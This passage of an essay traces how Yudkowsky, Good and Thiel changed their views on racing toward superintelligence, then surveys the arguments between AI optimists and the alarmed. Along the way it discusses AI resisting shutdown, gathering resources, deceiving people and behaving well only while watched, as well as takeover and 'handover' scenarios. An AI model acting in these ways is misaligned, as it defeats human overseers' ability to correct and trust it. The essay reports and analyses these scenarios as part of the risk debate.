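The claim that people can only choose between a superweapon and a superintelligence leaves out a third option, a long period of international control. Yudkowsky replied that even with safeguards, someone would create a superintelligence within the next thousand years or so, and that delay would leave humanity with the same basic options. That may be true, but if people used fifty years of delay to learn how to build a safe AI, their descendants would face the same choice with a better chance of surviving it.

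Yudkowsky's argument about conscience is also weaker than it looks, because an intelligence that *can* have a conscience may not have one. Without one, it could be more dangerous than a weapon because it could plan and adapt. In his own "spare atoms" scenario, an intelligence would direct the destruction, but people would still die.

Both worries apply to how Yudkowsky proposed to hurry. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wanted AI to grow as fast as the World Wide Web had, with programmers around the world contributing to a shared design. He hoped that politicians would not interfere and that people afraid of technology would be busy worrying about something else. If regulations came, he was ready to evade them, and he considered moving the project to Australia or even China. Yet he objected to bans partly because they would force AI researchers to work in secret, where the public could not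 supervise them or correct their errors. After the Singularity Institute was created in July 2000 as a nonprofit to bring about the singularity, he added a note saying that a private research team would now design the AI.

Danger may not have caused his wish to hurry. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, he was already planning to develop AI at full speed when he discovered the danger, and he then adopted the race against nanotechnology as a new reason for the same plan. He had rejected that argument by the time he wrote this, so he may have been too hard on his younger self. But the Principles support his account. He traces singularitarians' hostility to suppression to libertarian science fiction there, and only then looks for arguments to justify it. He also repeats one of his father's favourite sayings, that regulators would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry.

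He still thought this distrust of regulation had some basis. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he cites an estimate that the slow approval of medicines in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. However, excessive caution about medicines is a poor guide to technologies that might cause extinction, because regulators can withdraw a bad drug, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that killed everyone.

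### When does hurrying help?

Hurrying makes it more likely that AI arrives before the weapons, but it may also make the AI less safe. A simple model can show how these effects compare. Let *a* be the chance that AI comes first if people do not hurry, and *b* the higher chance if they do. If AI does come first, let *p* be the chance that it goes well if people did not hurry, and *p′* the chance if they did. Let *q* be the chance that humanity survives if the weapons come first.

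Without hurry, the overall chance of a good outcome is *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*, which equals *q* + *a*(*p* − *q*). With hurry, it is *q* + *b*(*p′* − *q*). Hurry therefore helps only if *b*(*p′* − *q*) is greater than *a*(*p* − *q*).

The numbers in this table are illustrative. In all three cases, humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving if the weapons come first.

| Policy | Chance that AI comes first | Chance that AI then goes well | Overall chance of a good outcome |
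|---|---|---|---|
| No hurry | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| Hurry with a small loss of safety | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| Hurry with a large loss of safety | 70% | 35% | 30.5% |

Without hurrying, *a*(*p* − *q*) is 0.16. With a small loss of safety, *b*(*p′* − *q*) is 0.21, so hurrying is the better policy. With a large loss, it is 0.105, so hurrying is worse. The two policies are equally good when *p′* is about 43 percent.

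The result also depends on how bad a war would be. If nobody could survive it, *q* would be zero, and hurrying would be slightly better even with the large loss of safety (24.5 percent against 24 percent). Someone who expected nanotechnology to kill everyone could therefore accept a much more dangerous AI.

The chance that AI would come first anyway matters just as much. Suppose it is 95 percent without hurry and 100 percent with it, while *p* and *q* stay at 60 and 20 percent. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if the chance that AI goes well stays above 58 percent. By 2026 nobody had built the general-purpose, self-copying nanotechnology that Yudkowsky feared. This suggests that there was more time to develop AI than he thought, though his fear may still have been reasonable in 1999.

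The early argument for hurry relied on the assumption that haste would barely lower *p*. Yudkowsky's six steps include the lives lost through delay but no loss of safety from haste. The question of whether haste reduces safety also arises whenever a developer races a rival it considers more dangerous, and some AI companies later used similar reasoning to justify building the technology they feared.

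### Bostrom's differential technological development

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) offered a more general way to think about the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom had presented an earlier version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. He also feared nanotechnology and tentatively ranked its deliberate misuse as the most probable way for intelligent life on Earth to end suddenly, with nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent.

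Bostrom agreed with Vinge and Drexler that people probably cannot prevent a technology with large commercial potential. But he thought they could influence how quickly different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. His policy, which he called "differential technological development", was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, governments could promote vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying the development and spread of biological weapons. In nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many independent powers have the means to attack.

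This policy allows more control than Nonsuppression does. If dangerous self-copying machines were much easier to build than defences against them, Bostrom wanted countries to restrict the technology temporarily and monitor its use. As a last resort, he would have allowed them to use force against a country that refused to join, even before it had attacked anyone.

Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could reduce other risks. It could advise governments and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he preferred superintelligence to come first.

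This reasoning works best if superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people can make it safer by preparing, Bostrom's principle could support building powerful AI more slowly while speeding up research on how to control it. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", without dividing AI research in this way.

Bostrom allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload human minds, so it might be worth developing first if uploading were a better route to superintelligence than AI. Someone who shared Leitl's hopes for uploading could therefore accept Bostrom's principle and still want nanotechnology first.

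## Who changed their minds, and why?

Less than three years after writing *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky stopped believing that people should build a superintelligence as fast as possible. He had concluded that the machine he once planned would have killed everyone. His change of mind is the best documented of its kind, because he argued in public before and after it. Good moved in the same direction late in life. The investor Peter Thiel, who had funded some of the singularitarians' work, later attacked them for wanting to slow down.

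Yudkowsky told his own story in a series of essays that includes *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). The essays teach lessons about reasoning, mostly using his own early mistakes as examples. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he is unsure of the order of events, or even the year, and that people who were there have already corrected him once. He also says he can't stand reading his old writing. A commenter on that essay thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky remembered. But many of his old mailing-list posts survive, so readers can check parts of the story against what he wrote at the time.

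### Builders and obstructers

At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions that the Earth would soon run out of resources. As he recalls in *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky came to see history as a long fight between scientists and engineers, who had raised living standards enough to support democracy, and opponents who had resisted smallpox vaccination, steam engines and anaesthetics in childbirth.

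He particularly disliked people who took a middle position, saying that technology had risks as well as benefits and setting up committees to regulate it. He suspected them of wanting either applause or a ban. This made it hard for him to become more cautious later, because any move toward caution felt like joining them. Although he knew he could die and was reluctant to learn to drive, he treated the future of humanity as if nothing could destroy it.

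His posts from 1996 support this account. On 18 November, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he announced a web page that offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he wrote to a nanotechnology enthusiast whom Fortune had interviewed. He mentioned the "materialist Utopia" that nanotechnology might bring, but recommended technologies for enhancing intelligence as far more powerful. So he already wanted to reach the singularity quickly at least a few weeks before the debate, in 1997 or 1998, in which he first noticed that humanity might die out.

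After that debate, Yudkowsky had a new reason to hurry, and the reason kept changing. At one point he predicted that if nuclear war did not kill everyone in 2000, grey goo would do so a few years later. By August 1999, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, he feared deliberately built weapons instead. In November, after reading a history of how the First World War began, he wrote that any half-sane designer could prevent grey goo and that he was worried about "nanowar". A grey goo accident and a war call for different precautions, but he concluded from both that AI had to come first.

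He also put numbers on the race. In March 1999 a contributor who wrote as den Otter quoted his estimates in a reply:

| Event | Earliest or most optimistic date | More realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| A self-improving AI becomes superintelligent | 2006 | 2020 |
| A war fought with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |

On these figures the war would probably come first, and Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving. Den Otter concluded that people needed a spacecraft to escape in, while Yudkowsky concluded that they needed an AI soon. So Yudkowsky already thought disaster was more likely than not when he still wanted AI built quickly. His later change required him to change his mind about which project would cause the disaster, but not to become more pessimistic about humanity's chances overall.

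### Why he trusted a superintelligence

Yudkowsky's trust in superintelligence began in an argument with his parents. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls that when he questioned Judaism, they told him experience mattered more than intelligence. He decided that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. He also thought it unfair that some people had more intelligence than others, and he wanted to raise everyone's.

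In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion. According to his September 1998 post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he was reading a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* when he reached a sentence about the point where extrapolation breaks down. He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. The 2008 essay describes the same decision but makes the moment sound less dramatic.

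When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as another attempt to belittle intelligence. His own ethics depended on his ability to reason, and nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, so he assumed that a mind far more intelligent than any human would also be far more moral. But the chimpanzee example shows only that understanding ethics takes some intelligence, and a mind can understand an ethical rule without wanting to follow it.

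By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning or it does not.
2. If it does not, every outcome has a value of zero, so nothing people do makes any difference.
3. People can therefore ignore that case when they decide what to do, and act as if life has a meaning.
4. Humans have argued about the meaning of life for thousands of years without settling it, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
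5. People should build a superintelligence that can find the answer and act on it.

His reply to anyone who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was that either doing so was right, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine was not wrong.

Let *m* be the chance that life has a meaning, and *V* the value of building a superintelligence if it does. The expected value of building it is then *mV* + (1 − *m*) × 0 = *mV*. This is positive whenever *V* is positive, however small *m* is, so Yudkowsky was right that the case where life has no meaning can be ignored. His mistake was to take for granted that *V* was positive. He did so because he assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and feel compelled to do it.

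Suppose instead that there is only a chance *s* that the machine cares about what is right. The world gains *G* if it does and loses *L* if it does not, so the expected value becomes *m*(*sG* − (1 − *s*)*L*). If the loss is as large as the gain, building the machine makes sense only when *s* is above 50 percent. If the loss is nine times as large, the threshold rises to 90 percent. His reply to critics left out the case they were worried about, in which the machine kills everyone even though doing so is wrong.

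Yudkowsky's memoir is less reliable about what he thought the machine might do. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that he had treated all progress towards superintelligence as good "without a hint of danger". But in December 1998 he wrote that the important thing was for the intelligence to exist, and that people could only open the box and find out whether they lived or died. This and the "spare atoms" passage in the Principles show that he had seen the danger but did not count it as a reason to stop.

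### The doubt about Brian Atkins

Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky traces his first real doubt to that year.

He still believed that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was right, and therefore that nobody could have a legitimate reason to fight over the project. This mattered to him because he found the idea of such a fight unbearably stupid. Then it occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Those people would have a reason to support a rival project that respected their wish. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the work, was probably one of them.

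Yudkowsky could have answered that if nothing is right, respecting people's wishes is not right either. But he did not want Atkins to regret his help, and he had a rule to always be ready for the whole world to see his thoughts. He also disliked leaving a gap in a theory he considered perfect. So he started working out how programmers could give an AI a set of fallback values in case it did not find any for itself.

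He thought this would be a small repair, but it forced him to explain in technical detail how a machine could have a morality. Until then he had relied on the machine to discover what was right, so he had never had to explain how it would. He later wrote that his reasons for starting the work hardly mattered, because he got better at the subject by practising it.

*Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), a Wired article published on 19 April 2001, fits these dates. It described the 21-year-old Yudkowsky as having spent the previous eight months on an essay about machines much smarter than people, so he must have started around August 2000, within weeks of the institute's creation. The essay became *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long study of how to design a benevolent AI. Its abstract leaves open whether a mind of human level or above would be helpful or hostile, and treats benevolence as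 something designers have to produce rather than an automatic result of intelligence.

But he did not slow down. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that in 2001 he called Friendly AI a "contingency plan" for an unlikely case, which let him admit a 10 percent and then a 20 percent chance that he had been wrong without asking whether the whole plan was a mistake. He gave up the idea of an open-source project but still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He also kept repeating the old arguments against bans. He refused to slow down in his exchange with Leitl, which took place in the same month as the Wired article.

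Yudkowsky concludes from this period that when people admit a mistake a little at a time, they can repair their arguments after each step and keep the plan that depended on the mistake. He thinks he should have stopped and rethought everything as soon as he saw that AI could be dangerous. Changing his mind gradually also helped him, though he gives this less weight. Once he had a fallback plan, he could question his theory of morality without feeling that the world would end if it was false.

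### The break of 2002

Yudkowsky dates the end of his old view to late 2002. He had written a draft paper on general intelligence, and a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that the AI it described was organized much like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it while building it.

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing a science fiction story. In the story, a mindless physical effect restricted what could happen in the future, and so also determined the events leading up to it. He now had three examples of things that produce very specific results: human intelligence, natural selection and his fictional effect. He looked for what they had in common and arrived at the idea of an "optimization process", anything that steers the future into a narrow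 range of outcomes.

On this view, an AI needs a model that links possible actions to their results, and a "utility function" that ranks those results. It chooses the actions that lead to the highest-ranked result it can reach. Nothing in this process makes the machine check whether its ranking is a good one. Designers can put in any ranking they like, and a more intelligent machine will be better at achieving the results ranked highest. Bostrom later called a similar claim the "orthogonality thesis".

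When Yudkowsky looked at his 1997 design this way, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as the design made sense, the AI would have collected general-purpose tools while it waited to discover the meaning of life. It would have turned everything within reach into computers with no programs to run and unused stores of energy.

The idea also changed what he thought about risk. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he writes that even after he accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, he believed the singularity itself could not go wrong if people survived to reach it. Now he saw that a well-meaning team with better arguments than its rivals could still fail completely. He thought researchers who worried that someone else would build AI first were comparing themselves with one another instead of asking whether anyone's design would work. To him, the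 only safe rule was not to step on the ground until he knew it was free of landmines. Leitl had used almost the same image against him in April 2001.

The earlier model of hurrying shows that this change alone could reverse Yudkowsky's policy, even if he still feared nanotechnology. If nobody knows how to make an AI safe, and the chance that it goes well is close to zero, people survive only when the AI does not come first. With the same illustrative figures as before, hurrying then cuts their overall chance of survival from 12 percent to 6 percent.

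He admits that pride had held him back too. AI researchers respected people who had written code, or who said they would once they had funding. Anyone who said he did not yet know how to proceed lost status at once. This explains part of the delay between his first doubt in 2000 and the break two years later, though only his own recollection supports it.

He still wanted a superintelligence. In December 2002 he wrote that he would gladly help a project to enhance human intelligence if anyone funded it with at least $100 million a year. Nobody had offered, and computers kept getting faster, so he stayed with AI. Years later he told an interviewer that self-improving AI was still the best way for intelligent life to survive and flourish, but he now wanted to know how to make it safe before anyone built it.

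Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected to this order in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that people who tried to solve the problem of friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, and thought a team that waited for it would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there was no point in finishing sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome.

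Both points can be true. If Legg was right about the timing, a cautious team protects nobody by holding back unless it can persuade other teams to wait or to use its results. Yudkowsky's new position therefore raised the question of how to slow everyone else down, but his institute took two decades to make that its main work.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and concentrated on identifying and managing the risks of AI, including the risk that it might destroy humanity. Few scientists were studying these risks. The institute kept its old name and continued to attract people who were mainly hopeful. For several years from 2006, it also organized the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, at first together with Stanford University and with money from Thiel. The summit was the best-known gathering for people who looked forward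 to AI, and the San Francisco Chronicle called the first one a "coming-out party" for transhumanism.

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. The sale included the institute's name and web address, so in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The new name referred to a field of research rather than a particular future. The split also fits the schools that Yudkowsky had described in 2007. The word "singularity" went to an organization closer to Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change, and the people who worried about an intelligence explosion continued the research at MIRI.

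Donors became more interested as public concern about AI grew. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of about $2.1 million over two years, and in 2020 MIRI announced another $7.7 million from the foundation. MIRI's researchers spent most of this period on the technical problem Yudkowsky had taken up in 2000, how to keep an AI friendly as it developed.

By 2023 or 2024 MIRI had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. It wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems much better and could keep them secure. The announcement linked to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case to a general audience in the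 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This was a second change of mind. In 2002 Yudkowsky decided that making AI safe was necessary, but he still expected that careful people could work out how to do it. MIRI later judged that the work would not be finished in time. Many researchers at AI companies accept the first conclusion but not the second. Yudkowsky reached the first by thinking about what a goal is, while the second depends on how fast AI is improving, how well safety research is going and how companies and governments behave.

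### Good replaces "survival" with "extinction"

Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good took this back in a 1998 autobiographical note, which he wrote in the third person. Good now suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

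Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition made the singularity impossible to prevent, and Good made the same argument. But Good's original sentence was also hopeful, because he had assumed that people would build the machine to save themselves. By 1998 he pictured them building it because none of them could risk letting a rival build it first. Such competition leaves little time to make the machine docile, and Good had promised that it would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was docile.

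Good explained that he had written the original sentence during the Cold War. In 1965, a machine that might save humanity from some other catastrophe could seem worth the risk, but by 1998 the Soviet Union no longer existed. This may be why he changed his mind, though a few lines in a private note are not enough to be sure. A writer whose book warns against AI made those lines public, and Good died in 2009 without publishing a longer argument.

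### Thiel, the patron who became an opponent

Thiel, who made his first fortune as a co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for the institute's Summit from 2006. In 2025 he described the people he had funded as a danger. According to recordings that the Washington Post obtained that October, he told a private audience in San Francisco that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science. He named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples.

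Thiel had explained his reasoning more soberly in June 2025, in an interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. He thought that progress outside computing had been slow since about 1970 and that society needed to take more risks. He did not deny that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI might cause a catastrophe. But he expected frightened people to accept a world government that promised to protect them, and he feared such a government more than the technologies.

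Thiel's own views may not have changed much. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, according to a report in Reason magazine, he told the audience that the biggest worry was a singularity that took too long to arrive. When he began paying for the Summit, the institute had already turned to the risks of AI, but Yudkowsky still hoped to build a safe superintelligence. By 2024 the institute was asking governments to stop the work. Thiel could therefore have come to oppose the institute without changing his opinion of the singularity. He did change his judgement of the people, and came to see the caution he had once been willing to pay for as a political threat.

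### What moved them

All three men continued to believe that machines could surpass people. Yudkowsky changed his view of what such a machine would want, and Good lost confidence that competing countries would build one they could control. Thiel was more afraid of what governments would do in the name of safety. A change in forecast alone was enough to alarm Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had never been a singularitarian and whose research on neural networks helped to make modern AI possible. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or even further, and that he no longer thought so.

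Fear of death or extinction could make people favor either speed or caution. It made Yudkowsky hurry in 1999 and hold back after 2002. His belief about which danger people could still do something about mattered more both times. This is partly why arguments that only stress the size of the danger often fail to change anyone's policy.

These few cases cannot show which side has the better arguments, or even which way most people change their minds. We know about them because the men were prominent and other people found their stories useful. A convert is especially valuable to the side he joins, so his story spreads further than that of someone who heard the same argument and was not persuaded. In 2008, Legg read Yudkowsky's account of his own mistake, accepted that friendliness was a serious problem, and later helped found a company to build the machine.

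## What do the optimists and the alarmed disagree about?

People who take superintelligence seriously now fall into two loose camps. The optimists expect the singularity to go well and want AI development to move fast, or at least not be deliberately slowed. The alarmed think catastrophe is likely enough to justify slowing or stopping it. Other critics object to how both camps frame the question, as *We're all going to die, but not from AI* does in Prospect.

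Despite their quarrels, both camps take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the take-off had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Three months later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares asked governments to prevent it from being built.

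Kurzweil is the best-known optimist, but he devoted a long chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to the dangers. In one passage he works out how self-copying nanomachines might destroy life on Earth in two stages. They first spread unnoticed for weeks, until they have used about one in every 10¹⁵ carbon atoms in living things. Then they multiply where they are. Fifty doublings increase their number about 10¹⁵ times, so at 100 seconds per doubling this takes less than an hour and a half. In October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy, who disagreed about much else, together criticized the United States government in the *New York Times* for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

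Yudkowsky did not turn against superintelligence itself. In his Scientific American interview with Horgan, he said that outcomes are not good by default but that hard work can make them good. Asked what he would do as king of the world, he imagined a well-paid research project on an island, where people could study general AI without publishing results that brought disaster closer. Even the halt that MIRI demanded in 2024 was meant to be temporary.

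### The argument for catastrophe

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out MIRI's case in a few steps. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the co-authors.

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

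They conclude that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They add that an aggressive enough policy could still prevent it.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 95 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, arrives at 81 percent for all four. At 70 percent per step the result is 24 percent, and at 30 percent it is below 1 percent. These figures are illustrative, and disaster could also happen in other ways, such as people misusing a machine that obeyed them. But they help explain how two people can follow the same argument and reach very different estimates. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, one of the alarmed, puts the chance that AI will wipe out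 humanity between one in five and one in three. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that it will if someone builds the machine with present methods.

In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, and considers this the strongest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer objects that the book leaves other assumptions unstated and undefended, including that the warning signs are already clear enough to act on.

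### Does intelligence bring good values?

Until 2002 Yudkowsky trusted that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. Bostrom named the opposite view the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Intelligence and goals are thus like two axes at right angles, where the position on one does not determine the position on the other. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses people as raw material without any hostility toward them.

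Bostrom added a second idea, instrumental convergence. More resources would help a machine achieve almost any goal, and being switched off would usually hinder it. Machines with very different goals may therefore all try to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In an article on the fear of AI, New Humanist notes that people could be both a resource for such a machine and an obstacle to it.

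The orthogonality thesis alone shows only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is likely, because companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants. Humans nevertheless invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Humans know what evolution selected them for, but most do not organize their lives around it. A superintelligence could likewise understand exactly what its makers wanted and pursue something else.

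Few optimists now claim that every intelligent mind must be good. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more modest argument. He points out that a paperclip maximizer would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet would never use that knowledge to question its own goal. He accepts that such a mind is possible but denies that this is obvious. He also thinks that learning and decency have tended to go together among humans.

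The alarmed can answer that clever and dull people alike inherit a capacity for sympathy from ancestors who lived in groups, so a pattern among people is weak evidence about minds with a different origin. However, the origin of today's AI systems is not entirely foreign, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and developers then train them to be helpful and honest. In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill also objected to the comparison with evolution, which did not select people for caring about leaving descendants in a world with contraception. Developers, by contrast, can put a model into thousands of invented situations, see where it goes wrong and train it again.

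I think MacAskill's point is the best reply on the optimists' side, but it has a limit.

 

Developers can correct only the problems they see, and a system that behaves well only because someone is watching passes the same tests as one that would behave well anyway. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told New Humanist about early signs that models can already deceive people and act to preserve themselves.

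The dispute is therefore mostly about how well training works, which philosophy alone cannot settle. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over a military contract, takes a middle position. He told Shapira in the interview *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, was going better than expected. He still put the chance of doom at 25 percent.

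### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who does not share the singularitarians' expectations, rejects an earlier step in the argument for catastrophe. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that stories of AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, which evolution gave to some animals but a machine need not have. He also found the paperclip story incoherent, because its engineers are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but give it control of the world without testing it, and the machine can outwit everyone but misunderstands a simple instruction.

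The alarmed have answers to two of these points. Instrumental convergence does not require a desire to dominate, and the machine in their story understands the instruction but has a different goal. Pinker's point about testing is harder to dismiss because it depends on what tests can reveal.

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he considers formal debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He offered written arguments instead, first that the alarmed treat intelligence as a single quantity, rising from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He had made a similar case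 in an email exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, objecting to the idea of intelligence as a "magical potion".

Alexander replied with a record of his and Pinker's past predictions. In 2022, critics noticed that early language models could not add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander wrote that by 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. He accepted that progress must level off eventually but saw no good reason to think it would do so just below the human level.

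Alexander also cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. Models are still much better at some tasks than at others, but if they keep improving, Alexander expects them to overtake people even at the tasks models do worst. He compared Pinker's objection to a joke paper from 2017, which argues that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a human.

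Alexander has the better argument about the growth of AI's abilities. According to a summary of Pinker's letter by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker had already conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them.

But a single factor behind test scores does not remove Pinker's other limit, the need for observation and experiment. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, built an optimistic forecast around the same limit. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which shares its title with the later critique of singularity forecasts, he expects powerful AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. He does not expect this to happen in days, because cells grow at their own speed, clinical trials take time, and laws and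 habits slow things down. The same delays would slow a machine that was trying to do harm, but a few years may not be enough time to stop it if nobody knows what it is doing.

### Will people merge with the machines?

Kurzweil answers the fear that machines will displace humans by predicting that the two will merge. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argues that AI will become part of human bodies and brains, and will therefore reflect human values. He still expected this in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In a critical review of that book, *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) reports that Kurzweil expects the merger to bring unlimited memory and wider perception. Kurzweil compares a mind to a JPEG file, which looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a USB stick. If he is right, it does not matter how much of a person runs on neurons. Altman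 also describes a slow merger in *The Gentle Singularity*, though he thinks many people will go on living much as before while some choose to "plug in".

Yudkowsky doubts that merging will come first. He told Scientific American that engineers built cars for a hundred years before they could start to fit a horse with robotic legs, and that a car would still outrun such a horse. Engineers find it easier to build a new machine than to improve an animal that didn't evolve to connect to one. So far events have supported him. By 2026 AI systems in data centres were doing advanced mathematics, while the few people with brain implants used them mainly for tasks such as moving a cursor or producing speech.

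Kurzweil's best reply is that people can merge with AI after safe AI has been built. If Amodei is right about biology, a safe AI could help researchers develop much better connections between brains and computers within a few years. But the AI would have to be safe during those years, before anyone had merged with it. Merging might make a good future better, but it could not be what made the AI safe.

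Even in a successful merger, the artificial part of a mind might displace the human part. Suppose the two parts start with equal capacity, and the artificial part doubles every year. After ten years, the biological part supplies less than 0.1 percent of the total. Kurzweil, who thinks a person is a pattern of information, can call this growth. Sarosiek argues that an uploaded mind might copy someone's patterns of thought but would lack the bodily experience that gives them meaning. If she is right, the same process slowly replaces the person.

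In 2026 people also argued about a "handover", a decision to let AI systems take charge of society, which would displace humans without any merger. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that no AI company has a good plan for keeping people in control of a superintelligence. The only better plan he knows of is not to build one. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, also rejects a handover but is more hopeful. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he strongly believes that AI can give all humans more control over their lives, though probably only if the whole industry leaves its "default path".

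### Do defences keep up with dangers?

Kurzweil's favourite evidence on this point is the history of computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. Programmers responded with something like an immune system, and although viruses still do damage, the benefits of computers are far greater. Kurzweil expects similar defences against engineered diseases and self-copying nanomachines, if people invest in them early enough.

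An obvious difference is that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. Kurzweil raised this objection himself, and answered that far fewer people would write viruses if they expected the viruses to kill people. That may be true of vandals, but it would not stop a group or a machine that is trying to kill people.

Defences must also improve as the number of attacks grows. A defence that stops 99 percent of 1,000 attacks lets ten through. If cheap AI raises the number of attacks to 100,000, the defence must stop 99.99 percent to keep the number at ten. Ten successful computer viruses a year may be tolerable, because people can restore their files, but a single engineered epidemic could be a catastrophe.

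Kurzweil was much less confident about AI itself. In his 2005 chapter, he conceded that no purely technical defence against AI can be absolute, because a greater intelligence will find ways around measures a lesser one designed. This is close to Vinge's argument about the prisoner with slow-thinking guards. Kurzweil hoped instead that AI would develop in many small steps in an open market, where it would take on the values of the society around it.

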